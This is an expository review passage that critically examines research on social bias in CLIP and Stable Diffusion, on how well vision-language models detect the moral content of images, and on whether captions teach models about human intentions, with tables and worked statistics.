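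Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training data and the other in the generated images. Girrbach and colleagues found many such categories, mostly female in the data and mostly male in the images, so excluding them probably makes the averages miss part of the tilt towards men. However, Girrbach and colleagues counted captions that stated a gender, so some of their S-shaped curve may come from the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues describe. Neither team could isolate the effect of the CLIP text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for Stable Diffusion, because OpenAI trained it on private data.

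Seshadri and colleagues make a good case that training itself exaggerated the imbalance much less than the first figure implied. But somebody who types "a mechanic" still sees an exaggerated imbalance, with hardly any women, even if most of the exaggeration was already present in how people wrote the captions. The training pictures included more women, but under captions like "female mechanic", so the word "mechanic" alone produces images like those where caption writers saw no need to mention gender.

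### Faces and the label "criminal"

The best-known claim about amplification concerns scale. Birhane and colleagues' 2023 audit, which found slightly more hateful text in LAION-2B-en than in LAION-400M, also compared models trained on the two datasets. The researchers used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database of people who had given consent and stated their own race and gender. All wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. Each model matched every portrait to one of eight texts of the form "a photo of a [label]". The labels were "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", and all except "human being" came from a test that OpenAI had run on CLIP.

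ViT-L/14, a large model, labelled 14.0% of Black men "criminal" after training on LAION-400M and 77.4% after training on LAION-2B-en. For Black women, the share rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. The model ranked "human being" first for only 18.6% of all portraits after training on the smaller dataset and 9.4% after training on the larger one.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, added two smaller models and found the opposite result for them. The table gives the percentage of men labelled "criminal", first with LAION-400M and then with LAION-2B-en.

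| Group | ViT-B/32 (small) | ViT-B/16 (small) | ViT-L/14 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |

The abstract's increases of "65%" and "69%" for Black and Latino men are in percentage points. The relative increases are far larger because the starting rates were so low. The results for the two smaller models contradict the general rule that larger datasets make models more likely to misclassify Black and Latino people as criminals. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, announced the finding in those general terms.

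The paper's 14 models are saved copies of only five designs, some taken one pass through the data apart. Only three designs had versions trained on both datasets, and the claim about large models is therefore based on a single large design. The LAION-2B-en version of that design trained for longer than the other version, on about 32 billion pairs rather than about 13 billion, counting repeats. Its data had also passed a looser filter. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

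The choice of labels matters even more. These are the changes for the large model, in percentage points, when the dataset grew:

| Group | "human being" | "criminal" | "suspicious person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +1 | +63 | -65 |
| Latino men | +6 | +69 | -75 |
| White men | -2 | +54 | -52 |
| Asian men | +50 | +29 | -79 |
| White women | -56 | +21 | +34 |

For Black men, the main effect of the larger dataset was that the model switched from the label "suspicious person" to "criminal". The combined rate of the two labels fell by two points for Black men and rose by 55 points for White women. The switch isn't harmless, because "criminal" is the more serious accusation, but the model trained on less data already gave Black men one of the two labels often. Birhane and colleagues concede that a different choice of labels, or a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse such results.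 They argue that standard choices were enough to produce the harm. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish that stereotyping increases with dataset size.

"Human being" is a weak alternative to the other labels because people rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being" when that is obvious. The portraits, with their blank faces, plain backgrounds and identical shirts, also look a little like police photographs. That could raise the rate of "criminal" labels for everyone, but it wouldn't explain the differences between groups. Those differences are the paper's firmest result. Across all three designs and both datasets, the models labelled Black men "criminal" more often than White men, and Black women more often than White women.

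### The same question with other tests

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenCLIP models of two sizes, each trained on the same two datasets. The large model trained on two billion pairs chose a crime-related label for 3% of about 11,000 FairFace portraits. In the Chicago test, the share labelled "criminal" alone works out at about 45% for the same design and dataset. The two tests used different photographs, but the difference in labels probably matters more. Crime-related and non-human labels together never exceeded 13% on FairFace, so the models evidently had harmless labels available and usually chose them. Animal labels were rarely chosen in either study, and *DataComp* (2023), which repeated OpenAI's test with labels for race and gender among the options, found non-human labels for at most 0.1% of any group.

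More data didn't make crime labels more common in the tests by Al Sahili and colleagues. In four comparisons, two model sizes on two sets of photographs, the rate fell by a point three times and stayed the same once. The researchers also measured how unevenly the labels fell. For two groups, their skew is

$$S=\frac{p_{\text{higher}}-p_{\text{lower}}}{p_{\text{lower}}}$$

so rates of 12% and 8% give 0.5. The average skew by race for crime labels rose in three of the four comparisons, most sharply for the large model, from 2.76 to 4.02 on FairFace and from 2.18 to 4.64 on the other set. This lends some support to the worry about large models, though the measure is jumpy when labels are rare. With rates of 5% and 1% the skew is 4, and if the lower rate rises to 2% it drops to 1.5.

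In Al Sahili and colleagues' main table, OpenCLIP's bias got worse with more data in 14 of 24 comparisons and improved in 10, which is close to what coin tosses would give. The comparisons cover gender and race skew for crime labels and for two kinds of personality trait. Yet the paper says that every bias measure got worse, and its abstract and results section contradict each other on whether LAION's data produce more or less gender skew than OpenAI's. The safer conclusion is that five times as much data from a similar source didn't reliably reduce the bias.

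Larger comparisons have had similar results. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found no reduction in a model's associations between gender and occupation when the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion examples. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied the snap judgements that people make about strangers' characters from their faces. It found that the larger a CLIP model's dataset, the more closely the structure of its facial judgements resembled people's. A model may need a great many captions to learn a prejudice that is faint but widespread in them.

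More data does seem to help with a different problem, which is models' reliance on misleading clues. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models for this. One task was to say whether a celebrity was blond. Blond men are rare in the test set, and a model that relies on gender will tend to get them wrong. Each model's score was its accuracy on the group it handled worst. Models with larger training sets generally scored better, with a rank correlation of 0.57. On a harder test, with cars pasted onto unsuitable backgrounds beside unsuitable objects, the correlation was 0.41, while the number of parameters had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05). These models differed in much besides data size, so the correlations are only suggestive.

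The 100-billion-example study found the same split, with smaller performance gaps between groups but no weaker associations. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A blond man's hair is visible, and a model trained on more pictures can learn to use that evidence. A portrait in a grey T-shirt contains no evidence about crime, and the prompt "a mechanic" doesn't specify a gender, so the model can only guess from what usually appeared with those words in training. Training on more captions from the same web makes that guess match the captions more closely but doesn't make it fairer.

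## Do caption-trained models know what people find right or wrong?

A model that links "mechanic" with men has learned a pattern in captions, which doesn't show whether anyone thinks mechanics ought to be men. Captions seldom state approval or disapproval, since readers can judge for themselves. But photographs of beatings do appear with words like "victim" and "arrest", and a model could learn from these words to separate cruelty from kindness, even if no caption stated a moral judgement. To test whether CLIP has learned this, researchers need pictures with human moral ratings.

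### Pictures with moral ratings

Most of the tests use the Socio-Moral Image Database, or SMID, which psychologists built for their own experiments. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018), in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, asked 476 online workers to search Flickr and Wikimedia Commons for pictures of concepts such as "cruelty", "teamwork" and "theft". They added some pictures of their own and removed any with famous people, logos or prominent text, which left 2,941 photographs. Because prominent text was removed, CLIP can't pass the test by reading it. A second group of 2,716 people rated the pictures from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"), and each picture received about 35 of these ratings.

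The raters also scored how strongly each picture made them think of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. These come from Moral Foundations Theory, a popular and much-disputed psychological theory that the five are innate foundations of moral judgement. The ratings for every pair of concerns had a correlation above 0.5 across pictures, so a picture that suggested harm usually also suggested degradation.

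By a common rule of thumb, agreement between individual raters was "fair" on morality and "poor" on the five foundations, though averages over 35 people were very stable. Crone and colleagues suggest that people might disagree because a picture is ambiguous (it could show play-fighting or an assault), because a viewer has mixed feelings about it, or because two viewers agree on what is happening but not on whether it is wrong.

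### Sorting good from bad with sixty examples

In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) used SMID to turn CLIP into a detector of inappropriate pictures. They called it Q16, after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for dataset makers, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening.

The method starts with two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and the same sentence with "negative". CLIP assigns each picture to the class whose text embedding is closer to the picture's own. Without further training, this did about as well as a network trained on ImageNet whose final layer was then trained on the whole SMID training set. Because a hand-written sentence may not be the best way to draw out what CLIP has learned, the researchers then adjusted the two text embeddings directly,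 in small steps that raised the probability of the right class for each labelled picture. This technique, called prompt tuning, keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and changes only the two embeddings, which no longer correspond to any sentence.

CLIP models of the ViT-B type exceeded 90% accuracy with only 60 labelled training pictures. The following results are for all 1,506 training pictures, with ranges that run from training only a final layer to training the whole network.

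| Network | Earlier training data | Accuracy on SMID |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 78.4–80.8% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, about 21,000 categories | 82.1–85.0% |
| ResNet50 | CLIP's image-text pairs | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP's image-text pairs | 94.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP's image-text pairs | 96.3% |

Part of the gap between 85% and 96.3% comes from the better network design. When all the models use ResNet50, CLIP's advantage shrinks to between 6 and 12 percentage points. The remaining advantage can't be credited to captions alone, because CLIP learned from 400 million pictures, while the thousand-category ImageNet has about 1.3 million. The comparison lacks a model trained on as many web pictures without their text.

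The test also leaves out the difficult cases. Schramowski and colleagues dropped 1,267 of the 2,941 pictures (43%) because their average ratings fell between 2.5 and 3.5. Many of these must be bland, but a picture can also average 3 because half the raters gave it a 1 and the other half a 5. The 96.3% accuracy therefore applies only to pictures whose average rating was clearly toward one end of the scale.

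In *Visual moral inference and communication*, Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) kept the neutral pictures and predicted the average rating itself. They fitted a linear model to CLIP's image embeddings on 80% of the pictures and tested it on the rest. With the neutral pictures included, the model still predicted morality ratings with an $R^2$ of 0.67.

The same formula fitted to written descriptions of the pictures reached only 0.43, and adding the descriptions to the images raised the score by 0.001. CLIP's image embeddings evidently contain moral information that a plain description omits. It is hard to say how much, because commercial software wrote the descriptions and may have toned down the worst scenes. The researchers also tried a second captioning service, which rejected some of those scenes.

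### Wrong, or merely unpleasant?

Schramowski and colleagues ran the finished detector over ImageNet, using stricter examples of bad pictures, and it flagged 40,501 images. Some were plainly right to flag, such as Nazi symbols and a person murdered with a screwdriver. In OpenImages, another large collection, it found a photograph of American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison, which human annotators had labelled with words such as "person" and "clothing". But the ImageNet categories with the most flagged pictures were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and the detector also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders, which people dislike but don't blame for anything.

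The choice of words supports the same conclusion. The researchers also tried "moral" and "immoral", and "praiseworthy" and "blameworthy", but "positive" and "negative" worked best before tuning. *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation* reports a strong correlation between how moral and how pleasant people found written episodes, except for emotional episodes written to have no moral content. SMID has few emotional pictures without moral content, and Crone and colleagues planned to add some.

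Pictures in which unpleasantness and wrongdoing don't go together would make a much better test. An earthquake survivor with a bleeding head is distressing to look at but has done nothing wrong, while a smiling pickpocket is pleasant to look at but is stealing. If CLIP's detector rated the survivor as immoral and the pickpocket as acceptable, its "moral" scores would mostly measure unpleasantness.

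The same doubt applies to one use of the method. Zhu and colleagues used their best model to rate *New York Times* photographs from 2010 to 2018, and found that pictures filed under New York or the United States scored as more moral than those filed under Europe, Asia, Africa or the Middle East. They describe this as an implicit bias in the coverage. It may be, but foreign coverage includes a lot of war and disaster, and a model that gave low scores to suffering would produce the same pattern regardless of the editors' attitudes.

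Much of the signal may also come from which objects are present. *MoralNet* (Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues, 2025) trained an older image network on SMID without any captions. The network put 27.4% of test pictures into the correct one of ten moral categories, while a classifier given only a list of probable objects got 23.6% right. The ten-way task is much harder than Q16's, so the scores don't show what captions add. But the gap of under four points suggests that a classifier can match most of this network's accuracy just by knowing that a picture contains, for example, a gun or a hospital bed.

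### From written wrongs to photographs

If CLIP places a picture of a punch near the sentence "I punched my friend", it should be possible to train a classifier to recognize wrongdoing from text alone and then apply it to photographs. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*. They took 13,910 written scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, each marked by people as wrong or not. CLIP's text encoder embedded the scenarios, and a small network learned to predict the marks from the embeddings. At test time, the researchers gave the network image embeddings instead.

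The classifier was mediocre even on text. It was right for 74% to 79% of ordinary scenarios, depending on the version of CLIP, and for 47% to 50% of a harder set, which is no better than chance. One likely reason is that CLIP's text encoder processes only about the first 77 words, while over half of the training scenarios were Reddit posts averaging 417 words, in which people ask whether they behaved badly.

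On photographs, the scores varied enormously:

| Test pictures | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own benchmark | 0.962 | 0.776 | 0.720 |
| Violent and non-violent videos | 0.807 | 0.645 | 0.743 |
| SMID | 0.591 | 0.552 | 0.511 |
| Pornographic and ordinary pictures | 0.243 | 0.837 | 0.243 |

The scores are F-measures, which combine precision *P* (the share of flagged pictures that are really immoral) and recall *R* (the share of immoral pictures that the classifier flags). The usual formula is

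$$F=\frac{1}{\alpha/P+(1-\alpha)/R}$$

Jeong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so recall counts four times as much as precision. This matters a great deal for their own benchmark, a set of 2,172 pictures, all meant to be immoral, found by searching Google for 25 keywords such as "armed robbery" and "exam cheating". With no innocent pictures to flag by mistake, precision is always 1, and a program that called every picture immoral would get a perfect score.

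On SMID, where 962 of the 2,941 pictures count as immoral, a program that flagged every picture would score about 0.71, higher than all three versions of the classifier. Flagging every clip in the violent video test would score 0.83, narrowly beating the classifier's best score. The paper also reports accuracy for the videos, and the classifier labeled 72.7% of the clips correctly, where guessing would give 50%. So something about violence carries over from sentences to pictures, but the table is poor evidence that a general sense of wrongdoing does.

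The detailed results are also discouraging. The version of CLIP that did best on text did worst on SMID, and the score on pornography ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 depending on the encoder. In the researchers' own benchmark, the average immorality score was higher for manspreading (0.837) than for vandalising a car (0.811), and drowsy driving (0.865) scored about the same as kidnapping (0.862).

Jeong and colleagues then had 172 people rate 100 pictures for immorality from 1 to 5. Pictures from their benchmark got a median of 4.10, which confirms that it shows things most people condemn. ImageNet pictures flagged by their classifier got 3.14, slightly above the 2.82 for those flagged by an earlier version of Schramowski's method. The researchers take this difference as a sign that text generalises better than a small set of labelled pictures, though both ratings are near the middle of the scale.

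### Does CLIP group pictures by morality?

These classifiers are trained to separate good pictures from bad ones. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, tested whether pictures with similar moral content already lie close together in CLIP's embedding space. They gave each picture labels such as "care, virtue" or "loyalty, vice". For each picture, they then ranked the others by cosine similarity and counted those that shared at least one label as matches. Their retrieval score, mean average precision, is 100 when all the matches come first. A random order scores roughly the percentage of pictures that match, which is sizeable with labels this broad.

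Plain CLIP scored 42.06, which may not be far above chance. A version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to avoid unsafe content did about the same. Condez and colleagues then trained CLIP further on 15,000 pictures, most of them with moral content, and their captions. With the ordinary contrastive loss and no labels, the score rose to 43.00, a change of about one standard error. To make use of the labels, they added a second term to the loss:

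$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\;\underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(s_{ij}-m_{ij})^2,\qquad m_{ij}=2\,\frac{|A_i\cap B_j|}{|A_i\cup B_j|}-1$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between image *i* and text *j*, and $A_i$ and $B_j$ are their sets of labels. The target $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the two sets are identical and -1 if they share no labels. If an image is labelled for care and loyalty and a text only for care, they share one label out of two, so the target is 0. Training therefore raises the similarity between a picture of a nurse with a patient and a sentence about a man feeding a stray dog, though they have no objects in common. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.4 in the best version.

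| Model | Retrieval score | Grouping into good, bad and neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 42.06 | 0.013 |
| Trained on the same pictures without labels | 43.00 | 0.013 |
| MoralCLIP, best version | 71.68 | 0.107 |

The last column is a silhouette score, which is 0 when groups overlap completely and 1 when they are compact and far apart. Even MoralCLIP's groups overlap a good deal.

In one example, the query was a black-and-white photograph of a handshake. Plain CLIP returned other black-and-white photographs, while MoralCLIP returned images of a person with a dog, people working together and two people in conversation.

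A captioning model wrote the texts behind the unlabelled result, so it doesn't test web captions. The model's short captions would describe two men shaking hands without ever mentioning that they had made peace, whereas real alt text contains more opinion. Another variant without the moral loss reached 53.77, but the researchers had swapped pictures and captions between examples with matching moral labels, so the labels still influenced its training.

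Condez and colleagues had hoped to collect moral pictures from web data too. They ran a classifier trained on SMID over ten million pictures from LAION-400M, and report that morally charged content was "both rare and typically benign". They used 1,997 LAION pictures, all as neutral examples, and took the charged ones from SMID and ImageNet. They partly attribute their finding to extensive filtering of LAION's data, but that is hard to reconcile with the rape and pornography that Birhane and colleagues found in the same dataset. The classifier may have missed much of the charged content, since SMID's photographs were chosen to illustrate moral concepts and look little like the average web picture. Even if only one picture in a thousand were morally charged, LAION-400M would still have 400,000 of them, far more than anyone has labelled by hand.

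### How both results can be true

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned from its captions what people find offensive. Condez and colleagues conclude that moral understanding needs explicit guidance and doesn't emerge from ordinary training on images and text. The two groups tested almost the same model on the same photographs but measured different things.

A classifier can read a single direction in the embedding space and ignore everything else, whereas cosine similarity adds up all the directions. Suppose one coordinate of each embedding, *m*, records how good or bad a picture is, and *r* stands for all the other coordinates. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine similarity of pictures *x* and *y* is

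$$\cos(x,y)=m_x m_y+r_x\cdot r_y$$

If *m* is 0.1 for good pictures and -0.1 for bad ones, the moral part of the sum is always 0.01 or -0.01. A black-and-white photograph of a beating might score 0.80 against the black-and-white handshake on everything else, for a total of 0.79. A colour photograph of a woman feeding a dog might score 0.50, for a total of 0.51. A search by similarity would return the beating, even though a classifier that uses only *m* would sort all three pictures correctly.

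Moral content can therefore be decodable from CLIP's embeddings without being one of the main ways they differ. The contrastive loss probably encourages this. Telling good from bad rules out at most about half of the other pictures in a batch, while "handshake" or "1950s" rules out nearly all of them, so representing morality more strongly would do little to lower the loss.

One of Schramowski and colleagues' findings seems to contradict this, but it may depend on the pictures they used. When they plotted SMID's pictures along the axes on which CLIP's embeddings vary most, the second axis separated moral from immoral pictures, even though they used no labels to find it. People had chosen those pictures for their moral content. In a random sample of web pictures, many of them of ordinary objects like shoes and chairs, the same axis would presumably account for much less of the variation.

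A content filter trained on labelled examples can use the moral direction, and a language model connected to CLIP's image encoder can in principle use it too. Image searches and CLIP filters mostly can't, because they rely on overall similarity.

### Whose judgements are these?

The direction a classifier finds depends on its training labels. SMID's raters were Americans recruited online and Australian psychology students, and nine-tenths of the people who searched for the pictures were American. Crone and colleagues had liberals, conservatives and moderates each rate every picture, but warn that the database may reflect a Western, educated and rich perspective. Jeong and colleagues based one of their three categories of wrongdoing on the US criminal code. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may mainly reflect the moral expectations of SMID's raters.

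CLIP needed only sixty examples, which shows that the distinction was easy to find. It does not show that CLIP had already learned American morals from the captions, because raters in Lagos or Jakarta would agree with Americans about most beatings and most rescues. Testing that would require pictures on which the groups differ, perhaps over alcohol, dress or how a child addresses a grandparent. If equally few examples could tune the embeddings to either group's ratings, the captions would have provided the information needed for several moral outlooks, and the labels would have determined which one the model matched.

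Even a small, fairly similar group disagrees about the moral foundations. Condez and colleagues had students label 200 pictures, with three students per picture, to check the classifier that produced most of MoralCLIP's labels. Agreement among the students, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.18 for fairness to 0.42 for care, where 0 means chance-level agreement, as it does for Cohen's kappa. The kappa between the classifier and the majority of students was 0.45 for care but only 0.02 for authority. A model trained on those authority labels therefore learns the classifier's distinction between respect and subversion, which matches the students' judgments barely more often than chance.

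### What newer models do with a moral picture

A moral direction in an embedding does not determine which end a system will favour, so a company could use the same sixty examples to remove pictures of cruelty or to collect them. To see whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to test a complete system, such as a chat assistant.

Recent benchmarks test such assistants directly. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives 13 models pictures without captions, so they have to judge from what is visible. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) alters the input while leaving the moral situation unchanged, counts any changed verdict as instability, and describes the models' morality as fragile. A model can also reach the correct verdict from the wrong evidence. *MM-SCALE* (2026) points out that a model may judge from the text alone or rely on details it has hallucinated.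 The benchmark therefore pairs one picture with several written actions and checks whether the model ranks the actions as people do and identifies the evidence people relied on.

*ABHBench* (2026) gives 12 models two versions of a dilemma about whether to sacrifice an android for information. One version is plain text, and the other is a chapter of the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, with pictures and a story. Nine of the 12 models chose differently in the two versions, at a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1). GPT-4.1 mini sacrificed the android every time in the text version and never in the game.

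Since the game also adds dialogue and a plot, the researchers added dialogue to the text version, and then images. With images, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 (2024–2025) sacrificed the android much less often, while several smaller open models showed no consistent change. The researchers infer that images have more effect on models that understand them better. The larger models may also have recognised the scene, since the game is famous and its players have argued about this choice online for years.

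The pictures may not have made these models' choices worse. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the influence of images as a fault, which seems right when a picture adds only irrelevant detail. But a picture of the android's face might make vivid something the text had left abstract, and many people would say that sparing the android was the better decision.

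Assistants also differ from people in which moral concerns they emphasise. Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues, in *Tales of Morality*, compared stories that people and language models wrote about pictures that had moral ratings. The people's stories drew on the moral foundations in a balanced way, while the models' stories relied disproportionately on some of them. Web captions probably did not cause this imbalance, because how a model tells a story depends far more on its training on other text and its training as an assistant.

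## Can captions tell a model what people intend or want?

A photograph of a man with his hand in a woman's bag could show a theft, or a husband fetching the keys she asked for. Whether he is doing anything wrong depends on his intention, which the picture may not show. A caption could state it, but caption writers rarely explain why someone is doing something.

### When two intentions leave the same evidence

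Let *z* be the man's intention, *i* the image and *t* its caption. A model trained on pairs learns from the distribution

$$P(i,t)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(i,t\mid z)$$

Suppose thieves and helpful husbands produce the same pictures with the same captions, so that $P(i,t\mid z)$ is equal for both. The sum is then the same whatever the proportion of thieves. A web on which every such man was stealing would have the same distribution of training data as a web on which none of them was, so no learning method could tell the two apart, even with another billion pairs.

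The premise rarely holds exactly. Thieves may look over their shoulders more often, and a photo on a police website might be captioned "pickpocket". A large enough dataset can reveal such differences, so the question becomes how much data a model needs. But some of the text still has to name the intention. A model could easily learn to separate people running in suits from people running in shorts, but unless some captions include "late for work", nothing in the data would connect the first group with being late.

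Captions that do state an intention can mislead in another way, because people mention some intentions more readily than others. Imagine 10,000 photographs of nurses leaving a hospital, with these invented numbers:

| | Going home | Joining a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses pictured | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Captions that state the intention | 1% | 10% |
| Number of such captions | 90 | 100 |

Only 10% of the nurses are going on strike, but 100 of the 190 captions that state an intention mention the strike, or 53%. If *A* is going home, *B* is joining the strike, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the rates at which captions mention them, then

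$$\frac{P(B\mid\text{stated})}{P(A\mid\text{stated})}=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\times\frac{m_B}{m_A}=\frac{1}{9}\times 10\approx 1.11$$

A model can learn only the product of the two ratios from the captions. If 4,737 nurses were going home, 5,263 were joining a strike and captions mentioned each intention 1.9% of the time, there would again be 90 captions that mention going home, 100 that mention the strike and 9,810 that mention neither. Unless strikers look different from nurses going home, a model can't tell which of the two cases its captions came from. Ten times as many photographs would give 900 and 1,000, so the strike would still make up 53% of the captions that state an intention.

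A model may also learn little from an intention that a caption does state. Go, Lee and Choi (2026), in *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, propose a way to check which words in a caption matter to CLIP. They replace one word with a made-up word of the same form and length, and measure how far the similarity score falls:

$$\Delta=s(\text{image},\text{caption})-s(\text{image},\text{altered caption})$$

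If replacing "picket" in the caption "nurses leaving a hospital to join a picket" barely changes the caption's match score, then "nurses" and "hospital" were enough to match the picture. Go and colleagues found that captions with similar overall scores can differ a good deal in how much each phrase contributes. They looked at objects, attributes and relations in a dataset of about three million image-caption pairs, but did not test phrases about purpose. The same method would show with fairly little effort whether CLIP uses a purpose phrase such as "to catch a bus".

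### What a language model can add

All of this assumes that the model learns only from image-text pairs. A chat assistant also has a language model trained on novels, advice columns and staff handbooks, where people explain at length why they do things. That text contains plenty of evidence that nurses go home after every shift and seldom strike. This evidence could correct much of the distortion in the captions, although ordinary text has its own reporting bias.

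*Deep Learning Approaches for Multimodal Intent Recognition* (2025), a survey, describes an early system that took common-sense assumptions from language models trained on text and used them to guess people's motives in images.

The language model can supply only what is usually true, though. It can't determine whether this particular nurse is going home unless the picture contains some clue, such as a placard. If an assistant guesses a motive correctly, the captions it was trained on may have contributed little. Experiments that give a model only the picture, or only the text, help to show where the answer came from.

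### What are the people in the picture trying to do?

*VisualCOMET* (Park, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) provides the largest of the older datasets on this question. The paper starts with the example of a man struggling to stay afloat. "A man in a black shirt swimming in water" is an accurate caption, but it leaves out that he is trying not to drown. For the dataset, online workers looked at about 59,000 film stills and described what someone was doing and what that person wanted, which produced 295,080 statements of intent.

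They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write such statements from different inputs. Three people judged whether each statement was likely given the picture, and the majority judgment was used.

| What the model received | Intents judged likely |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.9% |
| Image | 34.8% |
| Image, after extra training to describe the event and place | 36.8% |
| A person's description of the event and place | 52.6% |
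| Image and the person's description | 63.5% |
| (Intents written by people) | 84.5% |

The written description helped more than the image, even though it didn't state the intention. Somebody had already recognised what was happening, and a language model can guess the intention from "is making an urgent call". Captions may therefore teach a model about intentions indirectly, by teaching it to name actions. But the benefit depends on getting the action right. When a model had to write the description itself, the best score was 37.5%, hardly better than with no description.

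The test probably makes the descriptions look more useful than they are, because the same worker wrote both the event and the intents and could make them match. It also doesn't directly test web captions. The image features came from a network trained on ImageNet's labelled categories, so the comparison can't show whether CLIP would have done better.

In *HL Dataset*, Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2023) tested a system built on CLIP. They took 14,997 photographs of people from COCO, whose annotators had described only what was visible, and asked three new workers per photograph where it was taken, what the person was doing and why. For a photograph captioned in COCO as "a woman and a boy sitting in the snow outside of a cabin", the new explanation was "they want to have a good time together". "Want" was by far the most common word in the answers to "why".

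Other people rated how likely each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average over all three questions was 4.47, with reasons slightly below places and actions. A high score means the raters agreed that an answer was plausible, so three different reasons for the same action could all get a 5. Wanting to have a good time, for example, is a plausible reason for almost anything people do on holiday. As Cafagna and colleagues point out, the workers had no access to what the people in the pictures said they intended.

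The team trained three captioning models, ClipCap, GIT and BLIP, further on the answers to each question. ClipCap feeds CLIP's image embedding to a language model. The scores are CIDEr values, which measure overlap with human wording, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Where | What | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIT | 103.0 | 110.6 | 42.6 |
| BLIP | 116.7 | 123.1 | 46.1 |
| ClipCap | 145.9 | 176.5 | 78.0 |

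All three models did worst on "why". Some of that gap comes from the scoring, which penalizes sensible reasons for being worded differently, and people vary their wording more when they give reasons than when they name places. ClipCap's lead fits the idea that a language model helps, but ClipCap also used a different image encoder from the others, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

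The researchers also combined the three answers into short narratives, and training on these narratives raised the GIT model's score on them from 18.9 to 75.8. Before this training, the model described a picture as "two girls looking at their cell phones". Afterwards, it wrote that they were reading a text message on the street, "waiting for their friend". The new caption sounds much more like an account of what the girls want, but the friend may not exist. The model had learned that captions of this kind end with a purpose, so it added a likely one.

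### Why did somebody post the picture?

The person who posts a picture also has intentions, and these leave more traces in the text. In *Integrating Text and Image*, Kruk, Lubin and colleagues (2019) collected 1,299 Instagram posts and labelled each by its apparent purpose, such as promoting a product, showing off, expressing affection or attacking someone. Two of the researchers chose the labels together, without asking the people who had posted what they intended, and dropped any posts they still disagreed on after discussion.

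A classifier then predicted the purpose from the image, the caption or both. The metric was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a post with a given purpose above one without it, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Purpose | Image | Caption | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 77.0 | 93.9 | 92.8 |
| Promote | 76.3 | 88.5 | 90.1 |
| Show off | 81.7 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| Express feeling | 57.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
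| Average of all seven | 76.0 | 82.6 | 85.6 |

Selfies are easy to recognize from the image alone, but most of the other purposes are clearer from the caption. The model classified the same picture of the British royal family as entertainment when the caption was "the royal family" and as an expression of feeling when it was "my happy family", though it gave neither answer a probability above 25%.

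The caption's advantage may be inflated. Kruk and colleagues found many of the posts by searching for hashtags that signal intent, including #ad for promotion and #selfie for showing off. They describe removing symbols from the captions but don't mention removing the hashtags' words, so a classifier may have been able to identify promotion from the word "ad" with little understanding of persuasion.

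Even so, this is decent evidence that a caption written to accompany a picture can reveal the writer's purpose. The classifier still needed labelled examples to learn which wording went with which purpose. Its image encoder was trained on ImageNet, so the result doesn't show what CLIP learns from captions.

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Intentonomy*, tried to recognise such motives mainly from the picture. They started with 161 human motives from psychology and dropped those that a single photograph can't show, such as being on time. This left 28, including "in love", "health" and "being creative". The 14,455 photographs came from the stock site Unsplash. Workers imagined wanting to post one photograph but being unable to, and picked out the alternatives that clearly expressed a different intent.

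Agreement among three workers was about 0.60 on a version of kappa for more than two people. For the test pictures, the researchers relied on one expert, which made the labels more consistent but tied them to one person's opinion. They call these labels *perceived* intent. The photographers themselves may just have wanted to sell pictures or fill a portfolio.

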